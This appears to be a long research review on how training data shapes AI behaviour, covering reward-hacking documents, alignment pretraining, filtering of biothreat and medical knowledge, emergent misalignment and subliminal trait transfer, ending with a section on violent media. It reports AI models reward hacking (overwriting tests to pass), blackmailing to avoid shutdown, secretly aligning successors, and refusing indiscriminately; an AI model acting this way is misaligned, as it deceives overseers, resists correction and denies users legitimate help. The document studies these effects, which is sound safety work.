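Essays and stories differ greatly from an assistant's conversations, so a model would have to apply what it had read to a different setting. *Social Priors* (2026) cites experiments in which models acted on statements they had seen only in training. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the prompt (the model's context) doesn't contain those statements.

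### The documents about reward hacking

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the user wanted. The researchers used a language model to write two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other described it as always trying to meet users' intentions. Neither set contained a demonstration of reward hacking. The researchers then continued pretraining several models, each on one of the two sets.

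They tested the models on tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone, which a model could do by hiding the phone's faults. In the largest model of the series, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents that described Claude as a cheat, and fell to 3.5% after the documents that described it as honest. A separate model, Haiku, showed the same pattern, with rates of 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Two of the other models showed only part of it: in one, reward hacking didn't rise after the first set of documents, and in the other, it didn't fall after the second.

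More serious cheating stayed rare. In one evaluation, a flaw in the grading code let a model replace the tests for its program with one that always passed. Haiku attempted this in 0.09% of cases after training on the documents about cheating, compared with 0.02% without them. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of these attempts and most of the added deception. Some milder effects, including a greater tendency to echo users' political views, survived some kinds of post-training but not all.

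The documents were also far more concentrated than anything on the web. After ordinary pretraining, researchers trained the models three times on about 150 million tokens describing Claude as a cheat. In the discussion under *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, one participant asked whether the effect would stay strong if researchers scattered such text through the pretraining data instead.

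### Changing what models read about AI from the start

*Alignment Pretraining* reports an experiment of that kind. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were web text. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called midtraining, came from longer and better documents, plus some multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the test format.

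The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a short scenario with one acceptable and one harmful action. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can either give the successor the goals the developers specified or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI risk. The 2,671 main questions came from essays, blogs and podcasts, and the other 1,503 came from a textbook.

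For each main question, the team had language models write thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation, such as research papers, news articles, lectures and film plots. The AI took the harmful action in about half of the 15 million documents and the acceptable one in the rest. When the team added one of these two sets to a model's training text, it made up about 1% of the total. The team wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so results on those questions could show whether any effect carried over to new scenarios. The table gives the share of harmful choices by the base models.

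| Training text | Main questions | Held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, misbehaviour documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, good-behaviour documents added | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, good-behaviour documents added | 4% | 4% |

Filtering reduced harmful choices on both the main and held-out questions. The misbehaviour documents increased harmful choices by 6 points on the main questions but had no effect on the held-out ones. The good-behaviour documents reduced harmful choices almost as much on the held-out questions as on the main ones.

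Random guessing would produce a rate of 50%, so the unfiltered model only slightly preferred the acceptable action, and the model with added misbehaviour documents had practically no preference. A clear preference for harm appeared only when the team held the misbehaviour documents back until midtraining. That model was trained on less than a tenth as many of them, yet it chose the harmful action 67% of the time on the main questions and 60% on the held-out ones. Adding the documents after midtraining raised the rates to about 74% and 68%. Misbehaviour documents can evidently affect behaviour in new scenarios, but in this experiment they did so only when they were introduced late in training.

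Nobody has explained why the model trained on more misbehaviour documents behaved better. Its rate of harmful choices fell sharply early in midtraining, although the proportion of these documents in its training data had not changed.

### What remained after post-training

The team post-trained all the models in the same way, first on more than two million example conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of ranked answers. The safety examples were mostly about people asking for harmful help, with little about deception or power-seeking by an AI. The next table shows harmful choices on the main questions. The last column shows the results when the instructions described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

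| Training text | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misbehaviour documents throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misbehaviour documents in midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Good-behaviour documents throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Filtered, good-behaviour documents throughout | 4% | 16% | 7% |

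Post-training reduced the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one from 14 points to 4, but the good-behaviour documents kept most of their effect.

Surprisingly, the model trained on misbehaviour documents throughout ended up better than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that early exposure made the behaviour easier to correct, as in the 4chan experiment. But the model trained on such documents only in midtraining ended up worse than the unfiltered one, so exposure alone can't account for the improvement. The timing or quantity of the documents must matter too, and the experiment changed both.

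A December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported the opposite result. In the draft, a model trained on misbehaviour documents still made harmful choices 60% of the time after post-training, compared with 46% for the unfiltered model. But that model was trained on the documents only during midtraining, and its result matches the later one for the same timing. The draft also reported that benign fine-tuning returned some models to the rates they had before post-training. This pattern disappeared when the team used much more fine-tuning data, and they concluded that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". In the later version, the models kept roughly their post-training rates through more than 700 million tokens of benign training.

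The evidence is mixed on whether filtering still helps once a developer has added good-behaviour documents. Filtering lowered the rate from 9% to 4% before post-training, but afterwards the filtered model did slightly better with the instruction to be harmless and slightly worse without it. The team judged that the benefit didn't justify the effort of filtering or the risk of losing useful text.

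### Was it the harm that mattered?

The filter removed far more than depictions of harm. It deleted any document that mentioned an AI company, a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, or a general term such as "LLM" or "transformer". Filtering on "transformer" presumably also removed some pages about electrical equipment. The filter also deleted documents that combined a word such as "robot" with one from a list of negative words, which included "dangerous", "goals" and "consciousness". One deleted document described a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. The filter flagged 9.3% of the web text, which the team replaced by repeating documents from the rest.

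The researchers chose such a broad filter to be sure of catching hostile portrayals of AI. But they didn't train a comparison model on text with only neutral discussions of AI removed, so the experiment can't show that the hostile portrayals caused the difference. A model trained on almost no text about AI may instead imitate how decent people behave in the rest of its training text.

On a personality test in the same experiment, however, the filtered base model chose more answers associated with narcissism, psychopathy and manipulation than the unfiltered one when told to answer as an AI. The researchers think that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to random. If so, filtering left the model knowing less about AI and did not improve its character.

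Another problem is that the unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one answer position, which would exaggerate its apparent misbehaviour. The team presented every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%, and a weaker bias would pull a model's score towards 50%. The team also took the unfiltered model's pretraining from an earlier project, *Deep Ignorance*, instead of repeating it for this experiment. These differences could account for some of the 14-point gap between the unfiltered and filtered models. They matter less for documents added in midtraining or later, because the models trained on those documents started from the same pretrained model as the unfiltered one and still diverged widely from it.

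The team trained one model per condition, at about $35,000 each. Their error ranges reflect only changes in question wording. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%, but they could plausibly explain a rise from 45% to 51%.

The good-behaviour documents were also very close to the test. Each main question had about 2,800 of them, describing a similar dilemma and explaining why the AI chose as it did. The same model wrote the held-out questions, in the same format and on many of the same subjects. Stories that were less like the test worked much less well. For one set, the team added a kindly AI to public-domain fiction, such as a loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. The researchers suggest that too much of each story was plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to apply its example to high-stakes choices.

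The good-behaviour documents are evidence against deleting descriptions of misbehaving AI. Many describe an AI that considers a harmful action, sees its advantages and rejects it. In one, an AI could keep more independence by making its reasoning harder for people to follow, but it decides to make its reasoning clearer. A filter that removed every mention of misbehaving AI would probably delete that document, although documents like it produced the largest improvement in the experiment. In the inoculation experiments, too, bad behaviour did less damage when the training text put it in context.

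A reader of *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that the content of these documents mattered more than when they appeared in training. The later version of the paper supports that guess for good behaviour. Models trained on the good-behaviour documents only after midtraining made harmful choices 15% of the time after post-training, compared with 13% for models trained on them throughout. The documents also lowered average scores on seven ability tests, from 49% to 45% when they were used throughout training and to 47% when they were added late.

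### Larger models and more realistic tests

The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario supplied some of the test questions, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on how well aligned a model is and that post-training matters much more. One comparison in *Alignment Pretraining* supports this view. OLMo 3, an openly released model of similar size, chose the harmful action 15% of the time without the added documents, close to the 13% for the model trained on good-behaviour documents throughout. OLMo 3 was also much more capable, so better general training may bring much of the same benefit.

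In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents in conditions closer to commercial practice. Tomek Korbak, who developed conditional pretraining, and his colleagues took a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of good-behaviour documents and another on the same quantity of misbehaviour documents, and left a third copy alone. They then trained all three to reason, using mathematics, programming and other questions with checkable answers. They left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

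On the original multiple-choice questions, the three copies came out in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in *Alignment Pretraining*. The order broke down in more realistic tests:

- In seven tests of conversation, the two copies trained on documents usually scored about the same. The copy trained on good behaviour was less prone to blackmail, but the copy trained on misbehaviour did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.
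- Both of those copies did at least as well as the third on every conversation test.
- In tests where the models carried out tasks, such as programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

The copy trained on descriptions of misbehaviour did no worse than the copy trained on no extra documents, which is evidence that such descriptions are not generally self-fulfilling. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model and help it learn good behaviour later. Training on documents about AI safety might also make a model better at recognising tests, which would raise its scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI did not check for this.

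The result doesn't refute the original experiment. OpenAI added the documents after pretraining, and in a smaller quantity than *Alignment Pretraining* used in midtraining. But *Alignment Pretraining* found its largest effects on base models when the documents came late, so timing alone doesn't obviously explain the weak result. A simpler explanation is that the documents mainly teach a model how to answer questions like those they were based on. Turner has also been cautious about the hypothesis, calling it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

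*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found that a different kind of document changed how models handled unfamiliar dilemmas, and that introducing it early in training worked much better than introducing it later. The researchers inserted short comments into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reflected in the first person on the document so far, following a written list of values. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless. The models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens.

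Models trained on the comments from the start of pretraining made fewer harmful choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, such as one in which an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. Models trained on the same comments only at the end of pretraining did not improve on these dilemmas. The advantage of starting early was about 4 points in a smaller model with less training and 19 points in the larger one. However, late comments worked at least as well as early ones in helping models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers.

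Minder and colleagues also trained a model to ignore harmful documents, which is nearly the same as deleting them. This model ranked values such as learning and creativity highest, as the ordinary model did, while the models that had read the comments from the start put truthfulness and justice first. The comments helped much less if post-training did not use the same assistant character. This may explain part of the disagreement with OpenAI, whose post-training taught reasoning without building on the character in the documents. Another possible explanation is that a model learns values better from an assistant's comments on many subjects than from reports about AI in a narrow set of crises.

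Descriptions of people may also affect how a model behaves. *Social Priors* found that the way training documents described the users of AI affected how much a model trusted and cooperated with others. Text about misaligned AI had a different pattern of effects.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about AI fiction

Anthropic blames descriptions of misbehaving AI for some of its models' behaviour. In 2025, it reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the scenario had the model acting on its own with software tools. They argue that, without relevant training, Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in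 such stories do. They think it most likely learned this from science fiction.

One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a related test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training apparently became tied to the character called Claude, so a different name brought out more of what the model had learned about AIs in general. The rate of misbehaviour was still high under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the behaviour.

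The researchers also tried to change the model's expectations by training it on invented stories about AIs that behave well. Misbehaviour fell, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents about principles lasted through later training by trial and error. Stories failed in *Alignment Pretraining*, but Anthropic's models were more capable and its stories described the AI's reasons for acting well. Either difference might explain the contrasting results.

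Models also learned Anthropic's principles better from documents than from the same material written as questions and answers. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) suggests this may be because a model can quickly learn question-and-answer pairs as patterns tied to one context, while ordinary documents force it to extract more general ideas.

None of this shows that science fiction caused the blackmail. Good stories could improve a model's behaviour regardless of what had made it bad, and the researchers did not train a model without the science fiction to see whether it would behave better. They also lowered average misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1% by training on 3 million tokens of thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, a remedy that did not depend on describing AI.

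Anthropic's public summary was more definite than the research. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Futurism's *Blame Game* mocked this as holding the internet responsible for the company's own product. According to the research, the pretraining text could influence the model in that scenario only because safety training had not covered it, which makes Anthropic more responsible than its summary suggested.

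OpenAI is more tentative. It acknowledges that its models are trained on discussions of AI risk and stories of people losing control of AI, and that these could shape how the models expect AIs to behave. It is still interested in influencing those expectations early, but concludes that the documents it tried did not meaningfully improve its model.

Both companies' experiments added documents without removing any. *Alignment Pretraining* recommends the same approach, except for text that is dangerous because of what it teaches. For instance, detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching, and adding good examples to the training text would not remove that knowledge.

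## Why does filtering remove knowledge more reliably than tendencies?

A specialised fact usually appears in only a few documents, so a filter that removes them can keep a model from learning it. A model can pick up tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes from many kinds of text, some of which look harmless, and a few examples can bring these tendencies back. This is the best available explanation of why filtering has worked better against dangerous knowledge than against harmful tendencies. Experiments support several parts of it, but as a whole it is still a conjecture.

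### Removing knowledge of biological threats

The strongest evidence that filtering can remove knowledge comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a project by the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. As a precaution, they used published background knowledge as a stand-in for the most dangerous kind.

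Their filter searched every document for about 6,000 specialist terms that a language model had collected from scientific papers, and flagged any document that contained at least two. During the main part of pretraining, the team deleted every flagged document, 8.4% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, which included far more scientific writing, they used a milder version that kept flagged documents if a classifier rated them harmless. The classifier added less than 1% to the compute used for training. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, and the team trained the filtered ones on as much text as the unfiltered one.

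The table compares the unfiltered model with the one that had the milder filter.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge of biological threats | 43.2% | 33.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| Guessing the last word of a passage | 51.9% | 54.1% |

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The filtered model still beat the 25% expected from guessing on the questions about threats, but some of that margin may come from skill at taking tests. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original set of questions. The team had already removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues probably remained. When the models had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing four, the filtered ones did no better than chance.

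The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers on the deleted subject. The filtered models learned some of it but still scored below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that teaches a model to disrupt its own processing of a chosen subject, failed after much less fine-tuning. Even benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid it, but the same articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

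An attacker trying to undo this protection would find good training material harder to get than computing power. The hostile fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which many attackers could afford, but the papers it used came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. The protection also mostly disappears if someone supplies the missing information. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one, so a filtered model with a search tool could recover much of what its developers had removed. The team points out that a person with the same search tool could read the passage without the model's help.

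Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering works better on larger models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They either deleted whole medical documents or removed only the medical words and phrases from each one. Removing words and phrases made their largest model so poor at predicting medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they deleted whole documents, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computing. With either method, the models scored close to chance on two medical exams and did about as well as before on subjects unrelated to biology or medicine.

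Filtering has since become a standard baseline for newer methods. The main comparison in *DETER* (2026), for example, is between filtering and a method that keeps the unwanted text and uses it to make the subject harder to learn later.

### Why the same method does less against compliance

*Deep Ignorance* offers an explanation for why filtering seems to give lasting protection against scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. The team's explanation is that knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, while a tendency requires only a certain style of response. The team also suspects that a model may need some exposure to harmful text to resist a bad tendency, as *Safety Pretraining* and the 4chan experiment suggested, but that this doesn't apply to facts.

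A filter is more likely to keep a model from learning something that appears in only a few documents. Suppose, for illustration, that a fact appears in 20 documents and that a filter has a 99% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and a single missed document may be too little for the model to learn the fact. Now suppose that a million documents show people being cruel. The same filter would miss about 10,000 of them, which is plenty to learn from.

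Knowledge is also harder to restore than a tendency after filtering. Restoring a model's knowledge of a science takes thousands of separate facts, because the model can infer little about one from another. Complying with harmful requests is a single general habit, so every example of compliance helps to restore it.

The team tested their idea on two post-trained 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, and the filtered model was on average only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. When they put examples of harmful questions and answers in the prompt, the filtered model was substantially more vulnerable. Both models were fairly resistant to two other attacks, which used optimised strings of characters and changes to the model's internal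 activations.

The team had tried the same kind of attack, with examples in the prompt, on the models that knew little biology. Sixteen sample questions with their answers did not restore the missing knowledge, presumably because they did not contain the facts needed for the test. But to imitate a harmful answer, a model mostly needs to answer instead of refusing, and the example already demonstrates that.

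The comparison is only a loose test of knowledge against tendency, though. The models that lacked biology were four times as large, had no post-training for conversation and were tested on factual questions. The models from *Safety Pretraining* had a much wider range of text filtered from their training data, and the team graded them on how fully they complied with requests. Any of these differences might have affected how well filtering held up. The team also cautions that results from such small models may not apply to the largest ones.

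### How a model can refuse questions it does not understand

Rathi and Radford found that one of their methods for removing medical knowledge made models easier to teach to refuse medical questions. The opposite might have been expected, because Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity, and a model without medical knowledge might similarly have trouble recognising medical questions.

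They filtered individual words in two ways. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a blank marker replaces each medical word, so the model never reads it. They compared both methods with document filtering and with no filtering, using 1.8-billion-parameter models that had already learned to hold a conversation. They then trained each model to refuse health questions that people commonly search for and to answer general requests normally, and tested it on new examples of both.

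| Pretraining text | Refusal of medical questions | Refusal of general requests |
|---|---|---|
| Medical words removed | about twice the unfiltered rate | no notable increase |
| Medical words masked | slightly below the unfiltered rate | practically none |
| Medical documents deleted | only slightly higher than for general requests | nearly as high as for medical questions |

The model trained on data with medical words removed learned what the researchers wanted, but the one trained with whole medical documents deleted refused almost indiscriminately, which would make it useless as an assistant.

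Their explanation is that refusing medical questions only requires a model to distinguish subjects it has seen from subjects it has not. Recognising toxicity is harder because a model trained on filtered text has still read most of the words used in abuse, which also appear in novels, jokes and news reports. It has to judge whether someone is using familiar words to do harm, and filtering has removed many of the examples it would have learned this from.

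Researchers trained probes on the internal activations of filtered and unfiltered models. The probes could separate medical from non-medical words almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and this difference shrank as the models grew. But in the filtered models, the probes were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. This would be expected if all medical content were equally unfamiliar to those models. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse medical questions in general, but would find it hard to make it refuse questions about one branch of medicine while answering questions about another.

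The difference between removal and masking also supports the explanation, though the researchers do not use it this way. Both stop a model from learning to write medical text, but only removal keeps that text out of the model's input, and only removal made refusal easier to teach. Document filtering fits the explanation less well, because it also deletes most medical text but produced the worst result. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that it leaves scattered medical words in documents mainly about other subjects, so medicine is neither familiar to the model nor clearly unfamiliar.

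This kind of refusal is of limited practical use to developers because it depends on the subject of a question, regardless of its purpose. A nurse and a poisoner asking about the same dose would get the same refusal. That may be acceptable for a narrow, dangerous field of science, but it would not work for violence or hatred, which people have many good reasons to discuss.

### Bad advice about cars can make a model malicious

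A filter can remove a tendency only if it can identify the text that causes it, and fine-tuning experiments suggest that text may be hard to guess. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They trained GPT-4o on one set at a time and then gave it 44 unrelated prompts. Both kinds of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, but correct answers did not. One model trained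 on bad car maintenance advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting currency.

A toxicity filter would not flag polite but mistaken advice about cars. A stricter filter might not help much, since the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

A model can become misaligned without examples of bad answers to copy. In another experiment, the team trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. They rewarded inaccurate answers, and o3-mini also became misaligned. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so the researchers conclude that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it.

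They found some evidence for such a representation. They used a tool that breaks a model's activations into 2.1 million features, and looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers. Ten of these strongly controlled misalignment, and the most effective appeared to represent a toxic character. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed the bad behaviour. On this account, training on bad advice about cars makes a model act like a kind of character it had already learned about, most likely in pretraining, rather than teaching it malice.

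If that is right, a developer might try to prevent emergent misalignment by deleting such characters from the pretraining text. Wang and colleagues did not test this. It would be a much larger job than deleting one branch of biology, because unpleasant people appear in novels, histories, court reports and arguments between strangers.

What a model learns from training examples depends on how they are presented as well as on their content. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in the original experiment, neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational caused broad misalignment. A filter that checks only for insecure code would treat the harmful and harmless versions alike. Inoculation prompting also relies on the effect of presentation.

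These experiments exaggerate the danger from ordinary training data in one respect, because all the answers used for fine-tuning were faulty. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the effect depended on the proportion of incorrect ones. With text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A few mistaken car manuals among trillions of tokens of web text would probably have no noticeable effect.

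The tendency was also easy to reverse, since about 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. This fits the idea that a tendency resembles one general habit, which training can change quickly in either direction. It also supports correcting tendencies after pretraining, although an attacker can also exploit how easily they change.

Later work has confirmed the effect in many models, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still do not know why narrow training changes behaviour so widely. It also finds that the kind of misbehaviour depends on the data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. A single toxic character may therefore be too simple an explanation for the effect.

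### Traits can pass through text that says nothing about them

In emergent misalignment, an expert reading the training data could at least find the mistakes. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can also acquire a trait from text in which a reader would find nothing wrong. They called this subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) describe the experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, and it has three steps:

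1. The researchers told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers.
2. They removed any output that referred to the trait.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers and asked it about its favourite animal.

The student named owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

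Number sequences are rare in ordinary training text, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a certain animal and then had it reword 1,000 sentences about unrelated things, such as how microscopes work. Another model discarded rewordings that changed the meaning. Students trained on the remaining rewordings chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a teacher with no favourite animal, and eagles 11.1 points more often. When the reworded sentences insulted dolphins, students still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. The students evidently learned from the teacher's phrasing, and the content of the sentences made little difference.

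The effect is often weak or absent. With the other three animals, the rise was at most 3.6 points, and for owls it could have been chance. The teacher and student were also copies of the same model, and evidence that traits pass between different models is mixed. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) tested the standard version on four models and found a meaningful effect in only one. That version also failed to transmit a more complex opinion, that AI is superior to humans. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up related traits along with the teacher's own, so testing for one trait may miss part of the effect.

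Most web text comes from people, and nothing in these experiments suggests that human authors pass on hidden traits like this. The finding matters more for text written by models, which developers now use in large quantities, including to replace harmful pages. In *Safety Pretraining*, Llama rewrote pages for a different model, which probably reduced the risk. The risk would be higher if a model rewrote its own training text, and the developer could not rely on a filter that judges each page by its content to catch the traits. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each text and testing that model for unwanted traits.

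### Harmless-looking conversations

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in ordinary post-training data. Their paper, *Alignment Forecasting*, tests whether anyone can predict from a dataset how it will change a model's behaviour. In one experiment, they fine-tuned several models on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a widely used collection. All 1,000 had passed OpenAI's content moderation. The researchers then measured 15 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, with 200 multiple-choice questions for each.

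They also tried two ways of deleting 244 of the conversations. In one, an AI system predicted which kinds of misbehaviour the data would encourage, and a classifier removed conversations that showed them. In the other, they chose the conversations at random. The table shows how much misbehaviour the fine-tuning added, in percentage points.

| Model | All conversations | Forecast-guided deletion | Random deletion |
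|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

Data that had passed moderation therefore raised measured misalignment in three of the four models, but only slightly. Even these figures may be too high, because the team averaged max(0, rate after training − rate before) across the kinds of misbehaviour, which counts any decrease as zero. If one kind rose by 2 points and another fell by 2, the average would be 1 instead of 0, so random changes alone would produce a positive score. Random deletion nearly doubled the figure for one model and nearly halved it for another, which suggests chance effects are about as large as the effect of the data.

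The team is similarly cautious and describes the reductions from filtering as small. Three of the four reductions in its main comparison were about the size of changes it would normally ignore. When another model held long conversations with GPT-4.1 to look for worrying behaviour, GPT-4.1's average score on a scale from 1 to 10 rose from 2.82 before the fine-tuning to 2.95 after it. The rise could be due to chance, given that similar conversations get similar scores.

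A different test from the same paper is better evidence that tendencies are hard to find in individual documents. The team mixed 500 harmless examples with 250 that flattered users about bad business ideas and 250 in which the assistant deliberately gave poor help with programming, then asked a language model to remove the problematic ones. It caught only 2% of the deliberately poor answers, and 9% after the team reworded its instructions. Adding the forecasts about the whole dataset raised this to 21%. A single poor answer looks like an ordinary mistake, so the pattern is visible only across many answers.

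Filtering can still reduce a tendency if the developer knows what to look for and most of the tendency comes from one source. The team replaced 100 of the 1,000 UltraChat conversations with flattering business advice, and forecast-guided deletion then reduced the added misbehaviour by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

### How well the explanation holds up

The best-tested claim is that filtering can remove knowledge. Two separate teams, working with different subjects and different filters, found large effects that resisted attempts to undo them. But the largest model either team used had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that very capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses, which would reverse the trend they found.

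Facts are also harder to isolate in training text than the explanation implies. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. In their own experiments, randomly changing even a small share of the filter's labels made it much less effective. They could compensate by deleting more text, but this weakened the model's other abilities somewhat. In the artificial world of drugs described earlier, a model worked out deleted instructions from the warnings that remained, so filtering removes knowledge reliably only if the model can't reconstruct it from the remaining text.

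The evidence about tendencies is weaker and less direct. Filtering does reduce toxic output, by half in some experiments, so it affects tendencies too, but less and for a shorter time than it affects knowledge. The experiments on wrong advice, number sequences and moderated conversations show that a tendency can come from unexpected text, but all of them used fine-tuning. None tested whether such text has the same effect when it makes up a tiny part of the pretraining data, which is where developers would filter it.

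The evidence that framing matters is stronger, because researchers studying insecure code and inoculation prompting have varied the framing while keeping the harmful content much the same.

The two teams that studied filtering out knowledge disagree about whether filtering would also work against bad tendencies. *Deep Ignorance* predicts that it will not give durable protection. Rathi and Radford suspect that their results would extend to filtering for misalignment, including removing stories about misbehaving AI, but they did not test this. The closest available evidence favours the prediction in *Deep Ignorance*. In *Alignment Pretraining*, most of the benefit of deleting text about AI was gone after post-training.

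A direct test would train two models of the same size, with the same number of documents removed from each one's pretraining text. One model would lose documents containing a body of facts, and the other would lose displays of a trait, such as contempt for other people. Researchers would then try to restore the facts and the trait with the same amount of fine-tuning. If the trait returned faster than the facts, the difference between knowledge and tendency would be the likely reason. If both returned equally fast, the gap between the existing results would have more to do with the filters, models and tests.

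## Does exposure to violent media make people more aggressive?

Violent media probably has at most a small effect on aggression, and psychologists disagree about whether it has any. People who play violent video games more often are, on average, slightly more aggressive than people who play them less. The link is weaker in studies that follow people over time, and close to zero in those with the most careful measurements. Little of this research measures serious violence. The early studies were mostly about film and television, and most recent ones are about video games.

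### How violent media might cause aggression

The simplest explanation for why violent media might make people more aggressive is imitation. In 1961, Albert Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross at Stanford University had 24 nursery-school children watch an adult attack a Bobo doll, an inflatable toy that rights itself when it falls over. The adult punched the doll, hit it with a mallet and said things like "Sock him in the nose". Another 24 children watched an adult play quietly, and 24 saw no adult. The researchers then frustrated each child by interrupting their play with attractive toys, and left the child in a room with a Bobo doll. Children who had seen the attack copied many of the blows and phrases, while the others rarely did.

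In 1963, the same team tested 96 children to see whether film had the same effect. The average aggression score was 54 among children who had watched nothing, 83 after watching a live adult, 92 after a film of the adult, and 99 after a film of someone dressed as a cartoon cat.

Children can also learn an aggressive act without becoming inclined to perform it. In a 1965 experiment by Bandura, children who watched a film in which another adult punished the attacker copied the attack less than children who saw no punishment. When Bandura offered the children juice and stickers for repeating what they had seen, both groups did about equally well.

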